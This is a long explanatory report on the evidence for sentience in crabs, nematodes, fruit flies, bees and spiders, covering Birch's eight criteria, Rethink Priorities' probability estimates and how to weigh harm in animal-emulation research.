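Crabs' very high mark for criterion 4 is less decisive than it looks. Researchers in Buenos Aires found that morphine weakened a crab's defensive response to electric shocks, and that an opioid blocker cancelled the effect. The crabs still seemed able to move normally. But when another team gave morphine to shore crabs, the animals went limp. They also became slightly less willing to enter a dark shelter where they risked a shock, when dulled pain should have made them more willing.

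Birch and colleagues accept that opioids might just make crabs less responsive to everything. They still give a very high mark because several other drugs also alter how crabs and crayfish respond to threats. An antidepressant removed one crab species' usual preference for the dark. The mark means they are sure that drugs change crabs' responses in ways that fit pain relief, which is a much weaker claim than that crabs feel pain.

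The reviewers recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods. LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reports that the government agreed on 19 November 2021 to add both groups to its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill. The bill became law in 2022. However, *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* notes that scientists still disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

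The law covers some animals with far less evidence of sentience than true crabs. Penaeid shrimps, the kind that people farm, met only the first criterion. Birch and colleagues defend including them by pointing out that the law already protects every vertebrate, even though much of the evidence for mammals comes from laboratory rats.

### Sentience candidates

Legislatures have to decide which animals to protect, and *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) offers a way to do so without settling which animals are sentient. Birch calls an animal a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if there is enough evidence to work out what might harm the animal and to design precautions.

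An animal that falls short can still be an "investigation priority" if more research could plausibly make it a candidate and people already affect it in ways that might then call for precautions.

Birch's candidates include all adult vertebrates, adult insects, octopuses and their close relatives, and most decapods. Spiders, nematodes, insect larvae and penaeid shrimps are investigation priorities. Among the animals popular in emulation research, the mouse and the adult fruit fly are therefore candidates, while the nematode is only an investigation priority. The larval zebrafish is harder to classify because Birch includes only adult vertebrates and recommends more research on larvae.

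Birch explicitly rejects brain size as a basis for precautions. A fruit fly and a mouse both qualify as candidates for sentience, but this status doesn't rank one above the other. Birch would have citizens' panels or similar bodies decide what precautions are proportionate for each.

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, launched in April 2024 by a group of scientists and philosophers that included Birch, takes a similar position. Its signatories see strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. They consider it irresponsible to ignore that possibility. The declaration is a short statement of opinion with no grading system, but it shows that many researchers besides Birch take the possibility of insect consciousness seriously.

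### Meeting the criteria without feeling anything

A nervous system might meet any one of the eight criteria without feeling anything, as in unconscious learning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) argue that if engineers can build a function into a machine without any independent sign that the machine feels something, then finding the same function in an animal isn't enough to establish that the animal feels something. They still count such findings as evidence, especially when several kinds agree and each rules out a different alternative explanation.

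Some sceptics think the criteria are the wrong ones. The editorial *Sentience, Pain, and Anesthesia in Advanced Invertebrates* summarises Brian Key and Deborah Brown's argument that awareness of pain requires a kind of connectivity that human brains have and cephalopod brains lack. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey looks for signs of a self, such as enjoying sensations for their own sake or using one's own mind to understand what others feel. An octopus guarding a crushed arm would not meet any of Humphrey's criteria by doing so.

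Birch and colleagues reply that an animal could always conceivably show every sign without feeling anything, so certainty is too much to ask. Schnell and colleagues add that scientists already rely on such signs in mice and rats, and should accept them in other animals. This is a good answer to anyone who infers that rats feel pain from their behavior, but a weaker one to someone who infers it from the similarity between rat and human brains. Birch and colleagues themselves give the shared neocortex as the reason scientists agree about mammals.

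### Turning the evidence into a probability

Rethink Priorities tried to deal with unconscious behaviour by measuring it. Its researchers asked whether an animal shows more signs of sentience than people show in their unconscious processes. The work was part of the project behind Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, which covers 11 farmed species. Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains the calculation, which covered eighteen kinds of animal:

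1. Choose a prior, meaning a probability of sentience before the new evidence comes in. Duffy combined estimates that Marcus Davis, Daniela Waldhorn and Peter Wildeford had made in 2019, giving each person's view equal weight. Waldhorn had used phrases such as "very probably no", which Duffy converted into ranges of numbers.
2. Judge each proxy. Contractors reviewed the research on traits such as learning to avoid a food with bad effects, and recorded a verdict for each animal. "Likely no" became a probability between 0 and 0.25, "lean no" 0.25 to 0.5, "lean yes" 0.5 to 0.75, and "likely yes" 0.75 to 1. "Unknown" became zero.
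3. Run 10,000 simulations. In each one, the program picks a probability at random from the range for each trait, then tosses a coin weighted by that probability to decide whether the animal has the trait. It adds up the traits the animal ends up with.
4. Compare this total with the total for unconscious human processes. If the animal's total is higher, its probability of sentience rises above the prior. If it is lower, the probability falls.

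Duffy deliberately limited the effect of the last step by raising the ratio of the two totals to the power of a quarter. If an animal's total is twice the unconscious human total, its prior rises by only about 19 percent, for example from 0.30 to 0.36. Duffy calls the choice of a quarter somewhat arbitrary and thinks a half or a sixth would be equally justified.

The results below come from the version Duffy considers most reliable, which uses only the traits the team was confident matter for sentience. The last column gives the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 10,000 simulations.

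| Animal | Median prior | Median result | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode (*C. elegans*) | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0 to 0.268 |
| Cockroach | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.018 to 0.570 |
| Ant | 0.258 | 0.234 | 0.032 to 0.580 |
| Carp | 0.310 | 0.328 | 0.081 to 0.912 |
| Fruit fly | 0.309 | 0.329 | 0.067 to 0.919 |
| Bee | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.038 to 0.905 |
| Octopus | 0.729 | 0.775 | 0.439 to 0.990 |
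| Chicken | 0.822 | 0.904 | 0.629 to 0.990 |
| Pig | 0.864 | 0.973 | 0.737 to 0.990 |

### How much comes from the priors

The evidence changes most of these numbers very little. The pig's median rises by about 0.11, the largest change in the table, and the bee's rises by less than 0.02. The animals rank in almost the same order as their priors.

The three researchers had not assessed carp in 2019, so Duffy gave carp the prior for crabs, and carp ended up with nearly the same median as the fruit fly. The carp figure mostly reflects what the three researchers thought about crabs, but someone reading only the results might think that Rethink Priorities had weighed the evidence and found a fish no more likely to be sentient than a fly.

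The priors also contribute a lot to the wide ranges. The three sets of estimates were so different that they formed three separate peaks when Duffy combined them. The bee's range of 0.038 to 0.905 therefore reflects personal disagreement as well as uncertainty about what bees can do.

The nematode's mean probability of sentience is 0.068, seventeen times its median. Duffy has since explained that the high mean came largely from reading one researcher's "probably not" as 10 to 35 percent, while the other two researchers had put the figure below 2 percent. Duffy now thinks 0.068 is too high.

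The median probability of sentience for crabs began at 0.311 and ended at 0.308. Birch and colleagues had called the evidence for true crabs strong, which seems at odds with a probability below one in three. Both results can be reasonable, because a grade describes how much supporting evidence there is, and someone who starts out doubtful can find a lot of evidence and still be doubtful, so a committee shouldn't read "strong evidence" as "probably sentient".

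### When nobody has looked

Scoring "unknown" as zero treats an unstudied trait as one that the animal definitely lacks. Suppose two animals have identical abilities and a prior of 0.30, and that unconscious human processes score 8. Researchers have tested the first animal thoroughly and found 12 traits, but have tested the second for only half as many and found 6. The first animal's probability rises to 0.33 and the second's falls to 0.28, although the animals differ only in how much researchers have studied them.

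The gap is small because Duffy's update is weak. If the power were 1 instead of a quarter, the probabilities would be 0.45 and 0.23. Weighting the evidence more heavily would therefore also make missing evidence distort the probabilities more.

Something like this may have happened to two flies in the study. Duffy used the fruit fly's prior for the black soldier fly, which people farm for animal feed, and the two had similar starting medians of 0.309 and 0.325. The median then rose to 0.329 for the fruit fly, one of the most studied animals in the world, and fell to 0.218 for the black soldier fly. The black soldier fly might lack some of the traits, but it's at least as likely that fewer people have looked for them.

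Birch and colleagues avoid part of the problem by stating that low confidence means there is little evidence, not that the animal failed a test. But an untested criterion adds no more to the count than a failed one would. In their review, every unmet criterion was unmet because evidence was missing. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* makes the same point about shrimps, which researchers have barely studied. Ranking animals by the number of criteria they meet therefore partly ranks them by how much scientists have studied them, and a laboratory looking for a low-risk animal to emulate could choose one simply because nobody has studied its pain.

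Duffy acknowledges that scoring unknowns as zero probably makes the estimates too low, and warns against reading much into the drops in the invertebrate estimates. Anyone can rerun the program with a different setting. One argument for scoring unknowns as zero is that researchers rarely publish evidence that an animal lacks a trait, so giving every unknown a fair chance of being present could credit simple animals with many abilities that nobody has seen. The team did allow some chance that traits judged "likely no" or "lean no" were present, which pushes the estimates up.

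These are fair reasons for someone who wants to avoid overstating how many animals are sentient. They don't help a committee that is trying to avoid causing pain, for which overstating is the safer mistake. Duffy also puts little trust in the probabilities, especially for very simple animals, and thinks the method is unsuitable for nematodes, so the committee has no usable number for the smallest animal on its list.

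Birch and colleagues fill gaps in the evidence about one animal with evidence from its relatives, so findings about crabs count towards the case for sentience in shrimps. This works well for close relatives, and it would probably bring the two flies' estimates closer together. It is harder to justify between a fly and a spider, whose ancestors separated more than 500 million years ago. In such cases a committee can at least record how many criteria researchers have properly tested, as well as how many the animal meets. The record would then show that a penaeid shrimp has met one criterion, failed none and hardly been tested on the rest, which is a poor reason to assume that it cannot suffer.

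## Applying the criteria to worms, flies, bees and spiders

Researchers have studied worms, flies and bees far more thoroughly than shrimps, though seldom to find out whether they suffer. Most wanted to know how animals learn, how nerves respond to injury or how a tiny brain controls a body. Their experiments are still relevant to the eight criteria, provided one considers other explanations for each result. A good experiment rules out at least some of the simpler ones.

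Some of the most famous results show cleverness rather than feeling. In 2025 Alex Davidson's team at Queen Mary University of London trained bumblebees to find sugar by telling long flashes of light from short ones, similar to the dashes and dots of Morse code. A phone can decode Morse code too, so the bees' ability to tell the flashes apart isn't evidence that anything feels good or bad to them.

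### The nematode

The nematode *C. elegans* has nociceptors and can learn. It backs away when someone taps its dish. In *Neuropeptides Are Involved in Elicited Reversal Speed Plasticity in C. elegans* (2026), Siu, Kokan and Rankin measured how this response weakens with repeated taps. Getting used to something is the simplest kind of learning and doesn't count towards criterion 7, which requires an animal to connect harm with something neutral. Worms can do that too. After eating bacteria that make them ill, they learn to avoid the smell.

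Worms also seem to weigh harm against reward, as criterion 5 requires. In experiments, a barrier of copper or concentrated sugar, both harmful to worms, lies between them and the source of a food smell. More worms cross when the barrier is weak or the smell is strong. How recently they ate also affects whether they cross.

Oressia Zalucki and colleagues worked out how few neurons a worm needs to make such a trade-off. Worms retreat from the chemical octanol, and the presence of food changes how quickly they do it. Two sensory neurons detect the octanol and the food, two more adjust the response, and a fifth passes the command to the neurons that control movement. Similar circuits run reflexes in the mammalian spinal cord. Zalucki's team concluded that trade-offs are poor evidence of sentience, as the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine had argued in 2020. Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch suggest making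 the criterion stricter by looking for animals that weigh future risks and opportunities using many sources of information.

In *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response* (2023), Tee, Young and colleagues put four worms at a time on a small patch of food and passed an alternating current through the dish. Worms on food normally crawl at about 0.1 millimetres per second, but at 30 volts they sped up two- to threefold and left the patch. They were still moving fast a minute and a half after a five-second shock.

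The researchers tested several explanations that don't involve a lasting internal state:

- **Heat.** The current might have warmed the dish. A five-second shock didn't measurably raise the temperature, and mutant worms that can't sense temperature sped up anyway.
- **Muscles.** The current might have worked directly on the worms' muscles. But the response became weaker when the researchers suppressed a particular gene in neurons. In mutants with a faulty copy, repairing the gene only in the muscles didn't restore the response.
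- **Lack of food.** Worms crawl faster when they leave food. These worms sped up just as much when food covered the whole area.

*Tracking AC Electric Stimulation–Induced Persistent Locomotion Behavior in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* explains that a brief shock lets researchers in this kind of experiment distinguish a lasting state of the nervous system from the effects of continuing stimulation.

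Tee and colleagues suggest the state may be a form of emotion similar to fear. They use a framework by David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs, who proposed four marks of emotion that researchers can look for in any animal. An emotion outlasts its cause, grows with the cause's strength, is good or bad for the animal, and affects how the animal responds to other things.

The worms clearly show persistence, but the other three marks are doubtful. The claim that a stronger shock produces a stronger response rests on two voltages. At 75 volts most worms slowed down during the shock and sped up only afterwards, and if the shock lasted a full minute they didn't speed up at all. The evidence that the shock is bad for the worms is that they ignored food, but the shock might have switched off their response to food. They also sped away in no particular direction. A better test would be whether worms learn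 to avoid a smell that comes before a shock.

A response can outlast its trigger without any feeling. A stairwell light on a timer can stay on for a minute after someone presses the switch. The worm seems to have something like a timer, since mutants that can't process certain signalling chemicals kept moving fast for much longer than normal worms.

The worm also does badly on criterion 2, which requires brain regions that combine information from different senses. In the comments on *Can insects feel pain?*, a 2022 forum summary by Barrett, Chittka and colleagues, the insect physiologist Meghan Barrett cites Irvine and says that the worm fails this criterion. Barrett adds that the failure doesn't reflect a gap in the research, because scientists have the worm's complete connectome. Whether the worm fails partly depends on what counts as a region, since it does combine information about octanol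 and food, but in a few individual neurons.

### Injured flies

Healthy fruit flies rarely jump on a surface at 38°C, but at 42°C, which can kill them within minutes, each fly jumps about three times a minute. Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, cut off the right middle leg of seven-day-old flies and tested them in groups of ten. The flies' response to heat didn't change for two days, but by the fifth day they had begun to jump at 38°C, and they still did so three weeks after the injury. This resembles a symptom of chronic pain in people, for whom a light touch or mild warmth can become painful after nerve damage.

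The injured flies walked at the same speed as uninjured ones, so their hypersensitivity wasn't just restlessness. The researchers traced it to the nerve cord, where the injury had killed about 40 percent of the neurons that use GABA, a chemical that quietens other neurons. When the researchers kept these neurons alive, the flies never became hypersensitive.

Prokhorenko and Smyth (2026), in *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain*, have since repeated the main result. They tested the same flies before and after the injury and compared them with flies that had received only the anaesthetic. The injured flies were no jumpier after one day but much jumpier after seven. A few also rolled over or seemed to have seizures.

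The effect is therefore real, but its connection with pain is less certain. The GABA neurons died in the nerve cord, and Khuong and colleagues found no such loss in the brain. Similar damage in a mammal's spinal cord strengthens signals of harm on their way to the brain, but stronger signals alone would not show that a fly feels anything. *Descending control of nociception in insects?* (2022) notes that nobody knows whether the insect brain controls this kind of sensitivity at all.

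The result also adds little to the fly's score, since becoming jumpier doesn't count as learning and jumping does nothing to tend the wound.

### Frightened flies

In *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus* (2015), William Gibson, Anderson and others repeatedly passed a shadow over flies in an enclosed arena. With more passes, the flies walked faster and hopped more, and sometimes they froze. The shadow also drove feeding flies away from their food. They took a while to come back, and longer if the shadow had passed more often.

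A simple reflex would have ended when the shadow disappeared. The flies behaved as though each pass strengthened an internal state that then took time to fade. This makes a stronger case for flies than for worms on all four of Anderson and Adolphs's marks. But a state can build up and fade this way without being fear, and Gibson says in Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?* that the work can't determine whether flies have feelings.

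Drugs provide another way to test for something like fear. Anxious mice keep close to the walls of an open space, and so do stressed flies. Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues filmed male flies for ten minutes, each alone in an arena a centimetre wide (*Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, 2025). After a day alone without food on a vibrating platform, the flies walked more and stayed closer to the wall. A day with food and female company returned them to normal. Diazepam, which people take for anxiety, also altered this behaviour much as the researchers had predicted.

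Parts of this have more ordinary explanations. Hungry flies walk more anyway, presumably to find food, and a fly near a wall may be exploring the edge. These don't explain the drug's effects very well, but a drug can change a fly's behaviour by acting on the same molecules as in humans without relieving any distress. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues themselves call it questionable whether animals other than humans have conscious feelings.

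In 2013, Martin Heisenberg's laboratory compared flies that could control their exposure to heat with flies that couldn't. The flies walked in small dark chambers, and whenever one fly stopped for about a second, its chamber became unpleasantly hot until it moved again. A second fly received the same bursts of heat, whatever it did. The flies without control became slower and rested more. Heat damage can't explain the difference, because both flies had been equally hot. Scientists call this effect learned helplessness in rats and people, and associate it with depression. The experiment shows at least that a fly's brain keeps track of whether the fly's actions make any difference.

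Flies will also put up with harm to get something they want. In 2011 Karla Kaun and colleagues taught flies to associate a smell with alcohol, and the flies then crossed an electrified surface to reach the smell. This is the kind of trade-off criterion 5 describes, although the worm shows that a simple trade-off may need only a simple nervous system.

### A carousel for flies

Evidence about pleasure is much rarer than evidence about harm. Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth (2025), in *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*, gave flies access to a small spinning carousel. According to Leipzig University (2025), the researchers put 190 flies one at a time under low glass domes and filmed them for three to 14 days. Wolf Huetteroth had expected the flies to hate the carousel. Many avoided it, but some returned repeatedly. Bug Woman London's *New Scientist Insects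 at Play* (2023) reports that these flies stayed on it for up to five minutes at a time.

Accidental visits to the carousel were unusual among the flies that kept coming back. The dome was too low for them to fly there, and the researchers could tell deliberate walking from clumsy jumps. When two carousels took turns spinning, flies followed the movement from one to the other, so they weren't just returning to a spot they liked.

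This makes it likely that some flies seek out the spinning, but it is harder to say whether they enjoy it. Triphan and colleagues think that being moved about may help a fly learn to sense its own body, and flies could have evolved to seek such practice with or without pleasure. Moths circle lamps persistently, and few people think they enjoy it. The differences between individual flies are slightly better evidence of enjoyment, because a fixed attraction to movement should affect most flies in the same way.

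Flies also interact with balls. Harvard's *Fruit Flies Can Be Guided to Interact With a Ball* reports that Kenichi Iwasaki and colleagues found that flies learn to prefer balls that don't move. It also reports that this preference weakened when the researchers silenced certain neurons in the central complex, the part of the insect brain that some people compare to the vertebrate midbrain. These results are better evidence of learning than of pleasure.

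### Bees and hot feeders

In 2022 Matilda Gibbons, Lars Chittka and others offered bumblebees sugar water from coloured feeders, some heated to 55°C. The bees tended to avoid the hot feeders when all the feeders contained equally sweet water, but used them more when the cool feeders contained weaker sugar water.

The bees used colours they had learned to decide where to land, before they could taste the sugar. Their choice therefore can't be explained by strong sugar water dulling their sense of heat, as hunger may have dulled the cuttlefish's sense of danger. They must have compared the options in the brain from memory, which is more demanding than what the worm does with octanol. This still isn't proof of feeling, since a satnav can weigh tolls against travel time and has no feelings.

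Bees also tend injuries. In a 2024 experiment, Gibbons and colleagues touched bumblebees on one antenna with a probe heated to 65°C. For the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other one, and more than bees touched with an unheated probe did. The comparison with the unheated probe shows that heat, not touch alone, caused the extra grooming, and the choice of antenna shows that the bees registered where the harm was.

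But locating an injury doesn't always take a brain. A headless fly still uses its legs to clean a spot that someone touches. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, also note that rats protect their injuries after surgeons disconnect the upper parts of their brains. The evidence from bees would be more convincing if they changed how they tend an injury to suit the situation, for example by waiting to tend it when food is about to disappear.

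### Bees at play

Chittka's laboratory has also studied play. In a 2022 experiment, 45 bumblebees could walk straight to a feeding area or turn aside among small wooden balls. The bees often turned aside and rolled the balls for no reward, and one bee rolled them 117 times. Young bees rolled them more than older bees, just as young mammals play more than older ones. Males rolled them more than females, perhaps because females have a colony to feed, as Bug Woman London suggests.

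The way to the food was open and the bees could eat freely, so they weren't rolling the balls to clear a path and didn't seem to be foraging. In another test, the researchers let bees spend time in two chambers of different colours, only one of which contained balls. When the bees later chose between the colours with no balls present, they preferred the colour of the chamber that had contained balls. Something about rolling balls was therefore rewarding enough to change a later choice, which bears more directly on valence than any feat of memory does. The rolling may still come from a drive to practise handling flowers, without any pleasure.

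### Optimistic and pessimistic bees

People in a bad mood tend to expect the worst when a situation is unclear. In 2011, Melissa Bateson and colleagues tested honeybees for the same tendency. They taught bees that one mixture of two smells meant sugar and another meant bitter quinine. They then shook some of the bees for a minute to simulate a badger attacking the hive, and tested both shaken and unshaken bees on mixtures in between. The shaken bees were less likely to extend their mouthparts to the mixture most like the one that had meant quinine.

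Shaken bees might just be less willing to do anything, so in 2024 Olga Procenko and colleagues made bumblebees choose between two actions. The bees learned to go to one place when they saw a colour that meant a rich reward, and to another when they saw a colour that meant a poor one. After being shaken or trapped, they more often treated an in-between colour as a sign of the poor reward. General sluggishness can't easily explain this, because both responses required the bees to go somewhere.

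Good experiences seem to have the opposite effect. In 2016 Clint Perry, Luigi Baciadonna and Chittka gave bumblebees an unexpected drop of strong sugar water, and the bees then flew to an ambiguous colour sooner. The effect disappeared when a drug blocked dopamine, a chemical involved in reward.

In 2023, Caroline Strang and Felicity Muth found an explanation that relies less on emotion. They tested bees on a wider range of colours, including some on the far side of the rewarded colour. Bees given a treat were, as before, more willing to visit the ambiguous colours, but they were less willing to visit colours on the far side. Optimism should have made them more willing to visit both. The treat seems to have changed how the bees generalised from what they had learned.

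The newest work suggests that the state can spread between bees. In October 2025, José Romero-González and colleagues reported that a bumblebee was more willing to land on an ambiguous colour after half a minute with another bee that had received a sugar treat. Seeing the other bee without touching it was enough. The observing bee had tasted no sugar, so the treat can't have affected it directly. It might still have picked up excitement from a lively companion, and Strang and Muth's explanation could also apply. These experiments make a lasting good or bad state in bees plausible, but they don't measure its intensity.

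### Painkillers for bees

The most direct test of suffering is criterion 8, whether an injured animal wants a painkiller. Julia Groening and colleagues ran this test on honeybees in 2017. They put a clip on one leg of some bees and cut off part of a leg in others, then offered them plain sugar water and sugar water with morphine. Neither group preferred the morphine. The bees with amputations drank more of both solutions.

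This result would be evidence against pain in bees if morphine relieved their pain. But Faunalytics' *It’s Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don’t Feel Pain* reports that insects lack opioid receptors, the molecules that morphine acts on in people, so the injured bees may have had no reason to drink it. A fair test would use a drug already shown to reduce bees' responses to harm.

### Jumping spiders

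Jumping spiders have excellent eyesight, and those of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders, often by roundabout routes. In the 1990s Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson put *Portia* on a platform from which it could see prey in one of two dishes. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down, lose sight of the prey and choose between two routes, only one of which led to the right dish. The spiders usually chose correctly, even when this meant walking past the start of the wrong route.

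The spiders can't have followed the sight of the prey, because it was hidden when they made the choice. They must have remembered something from the platform. They look along the possible routes before setting off, so a simple rule such as "head for the start of an unbroken path" might be enough to explain their choice. Either way, this is evidence of intelligence rather than of a capacity to suffer, since planning a route doesn't require the ability to feel pain.

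Spiders may also dream. Daniela Rößler and colleagues (2022) filmed young jumping spiders at night with infrared cameras. For a short time after hatching, these spiders are so transparent that the tubes that move their retinas are visible inside the head. At regular intervals through the night, the tubes moved for about a minute while the legs twitched or curled. This resembles REM sleep, the stage in which people have most of their vivid dreams.

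Rößler's team still had to show that the spiders were asleep, for example by checking whether they were slower to respond to a disturbance. Even if the spiders were asleep, their twitching eyes don't prove that they were dreaming. If spiders do dream, they have experiences, but those experiences needn't be pleasant or unpleasant.

The evidence about harm is thinner and comes from several kinds of spider. In one experiment, jumping spiders learned to avoid a colour paired with a hot floor, but only if the researchers also played them vibrations during training. In 1983 Thomas Eisner and Scott Camazine found that orb-weaving spiders shed a leg within seconds when a venomous insect stings it. Injecting some of the substances that make stings painful to people had the same effect. This is good evidence that the spiders detect those substances, but shedding a leg so quickly could easily be a reflex.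 Nobody seems to have tested whether a jumping spider tends a wound or seeks a painkiller.

### Insects that carry on regardless

The classic case against insect pain comes from a 1984 review by Craig Eisemann and colleagues. They pointed out that an insect with a crushed foot keeps putting its full weight on that foot. One of them had seen a locust keep eating while being eaten by a mantis. A dog with a crushed paw limps, which protects the injury, so an insect that doesn't limp seems to lack one of the main benefits of pain.

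Later research has weakened some of the review's other arguments. One was that insects lack nociceptors, but Faunalytics notes that researchers have since found them. The observations of injured insects are harder to dismiss.

A common objection to insect pain is that insects suppress their response to injury when something else matters more. Male mantises, for example, go on mating while the female eats them. IFLScience's *Insects Probably Feel Pain, With Big Implications For How We Treat Them* relays the argument that this makes pain more plausible, because it suggests that the brain can override the response. Soldiers can feel pain, yet they sometimes don't notice serious wounds until a battle is over.

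This reply is reasonable for a mantis with one chance to mate, but it can't apply to every case. If guarding a wound and ignoring one are both evidence of pain, no behaviour could count as evidence against pain. The reply works only if the same insect protects the same injury when nothing more urgent is happening, and the insect with the crushed foot wasn't doing anything obviously urgent.

An insect that doesn't limp after an injury may still be able to feel pain. Khuong's flies walked as fast as ever seven days after losing a leg, but by then the sensory neurons in the stump had withered, and stimulating the stump produced no response. If the stump sends no signals, a fly would have no reason to favour that side, even if it could feel pain.

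Fruit flies normally walk towards light, but *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* describes how they stop doing so, or even avoid light, if someone clips their wings. Gluing the wings has the same effect and damaging other organs doesn't, so the flies are responding to being unable to fly rather than to an injury.

Other sceptics point to the simplicity of the insect nervous system. A review that Faunalytics summarises in *Insects, Pain, And Robotics* still does not rule out insect pain, because nobody knows what wiring or minimum brain size is needed for experience.

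### Flies above bees

In *Can insects feel pain?* (2022), Gibbons, Crump and colleagues applied the eight criteria to six insect orders, which are large groups of related species. The results for adults were as follows.

| Order | Familiar members | Criteria met | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diptera | Flies, mosquitoes | 6 | Strong |
| Blattodea | Cockroaches, termites | 6 | Strong |
| Hymenoptera | Bees, wasps, ants | 3 or 4 | Substantial |
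| Lepidoptera | Butterflies, moths | 3 or 4 | Substantial |
| Orthoptera | Grasshoppers, crickets | 3 or 4 | Substantial |
| Coleoptera | Beetles | Fewer than 3 | Below substantial |

Flies and cockroaches have the two top scores in the review, meeting six criteria each. According to Fischer and colleagues' account of it, both meet the four criteria about the nervous system and the one about learning. Flies also meet the criterion about trade-offs, and cockroaches meet the one about protecting an injury.

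The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* points out that flies and cockroaches scored higher than some animals that British law already protects. Even true crabs, which it protects, met only five criteria. Flies now have the same score as octopuses.

Fruit flies score higher on the criteria than honeybees, although a honeybee has about six times as many neurons, so evidence of pain doesn't always increase with neuron count. The scores don't show that flies are more likely than bees to suffer, because bees lost points where the evidence was missing or weak, and the reviewers found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion. Geneticists have spent a century building tools for fruit flies, which make it much easier to find a fly's nociceptors and trace where they lead, while bee researchers have mostly studied learning, navigation and social life.

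An animal's score can depend heavily on how much scientists have studied it, even when its sentience hasn't changed. Fischer and colleagues worked out that birds would have met three of the eight criteria in 1969, just before the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to some of them. That is fewer than flies meet now. Scientists have studied birds more since then.

The bee's score is also out of date, because the experiment in which bumblebees groomed a burnt antenna appeared two years after the review. If the reviewers accepted that it met criterion 6, the total for bees, wasps and ants would rise to four or five, and five would count as strong evidence.

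Another problem is that the reviewers scored whole orders by pooling evidence from different species, so a result from one fly species could count for every fly and mosquito. Fischer and colleagues note that most of the data on Hymenoptera come from fairly large social bees and wasps, while most species in that order are tiny solitary wasps that lay their eggs in other insects. If the evidence for all insects were pooled, they would meet seven criteria, although no single order meets more than six.

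A sceptic can also question how much meeting six criteria shows. Fischer and colleagues list systems that meet some of the criteria even though most people consider them unconscious. Unconscious people meet all four criteria about the nervous system, and cats without the upper parts of their brains can learn simple associations. These two examples cover five of the six criteria that flies meet, all except trade-offs. The cockroach's sixth criterion is protecting injuries, which rats also do after similar surgery.

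This objection is weaker than it looks. An unconscious person has the nerves and brain regions for pain because the same person can feel pain when awake, so finding them in a fly is relevant to whether a fly can ever feel pain, even if it doesn't settle the matter. Also, no unconscious system on the list meets all six criteria. Fischer and colleagues accept that animals that feel nothing will sometimes meet them, because the criteria are meant for deciding when to take precautions.

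The review's results for young insects match neuron counts even less closely. Gibbons and colleagues found that fly larvae meet three or four criteria, which puts them in the same grade as adult bees. A newly hatched fruit fly larva has about 3,000 neurons in its brain, less than 0.5% of a honeybee's total. Researchers already have a complete connectome of that brain, so it is an obvious candidate for early emulation.

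## Combining the chance of sentience with the intensity of feeling

An animal could meet all eight criteria for sentience and still feel very little. Buhler (2026), in *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, thinks that advocates for shrimps and insects overlook this, since they usually argue from the animals' huge numbers and the evidence that they are sentient. Someone could be certain that shrimps feel pain and still think the pain too faint for millions of shrimps to outweigh a few pigs. Buhler doesn't claim that the pain is that faint, only that evidence of sentience can't show whether it is. People who prioritize pigs also need an argument about welfare ranges.

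Derek Shiller, who ties the badness of pain to its role, replied to Buhler that a reasonable chance of a wide range is enough, even without positive evidence, if there is no strong evidence against it. For example, a 10 percent chance that a shrimp's range is a tenth of a human's makes its expected range at least 0.01 of a human's. Shiller doesn't regard a small brain as strong evidence of faint feelings.

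Buhler answered that this depends on the principle of indifference, a starting assumption that spreads belief evenly when there is no reason to favour one option. But belief could be spread evenly over cells instead of animals, which would give a shrimp far less than a pig. Not knowing the ratio between a shrimp's range and a human's is also different from believing that the ratio is 1. One could instead accept any figure between 0 and about 1, but then many comparisons between species have no answer. That position is consistent, but it doesn't help a committee that has to approve one animal or another. Buhler conceded that for people who insist on a starting figure, counting everyone roughly equally may be the best option.

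In the same discussion, Vasco Grilo, who estimates the cost-effectiveness of animal charities, supported Buhler with a calculation about seatbelts. Driving ten kilometres in Great Britain without one adds about a 1 in 73 million chance of a death, yet people still wear them. A recent estimate of the probability that shrimps are sentient is 40 percent. Someone who takes the driving risk seriously can't dismiss shrimps as too unlikely to feel anything, and would have to argue instead that their feelings are weak.

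This works for shrimps and bees, but less well for the nematode, whose median probability of sentience was only 0.004. Grilo later wrote that the probability for invertebrates in general may be far below 1 percent. The probability of sentience is still heavily disputed for the smallest animals.

### Three numbers to multiply

To compare the harm that experiments might do to different animals, a committee needs the probability of sentience and the welfare range. It also needs to know how bad the experiment is by the animal's own standards. The three combine as follows:

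expected harm per hour = probability of sentience × welfare range × share of the negative range reached

The last factor is how far the animal has gone from neutral towards the worst it can feel. In a hypothetical example from Rethink Priorities, a hen's welfare range is 0.1, caged hens are half as badly off as they could be, and hens in a cage-free barn are a quarter as badly off as they could be. Moving a hen from a cage to the barn then gains 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 of the human equivalent for as long as she lives there.

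Ranking animals by their probability of sentience alone can give the opposite order to ranking them by that probability multiplied by their welfare range. In Duffy's simulations, bees have a slightly higher mean probability of sentience than carp, but carp have a higher mean product. Dividing the mean product by the mean probability gives a rough welfare range for each animal if it is sentient.

| | Bee | Carp |
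|---|---|---|
| Probability of sentience | 0.466 | 0.453 |
| Welfare range if sentient | 0.318 | 0.386 |
| Share of negative range reached | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm per hour | 0.074 | 0.087 |

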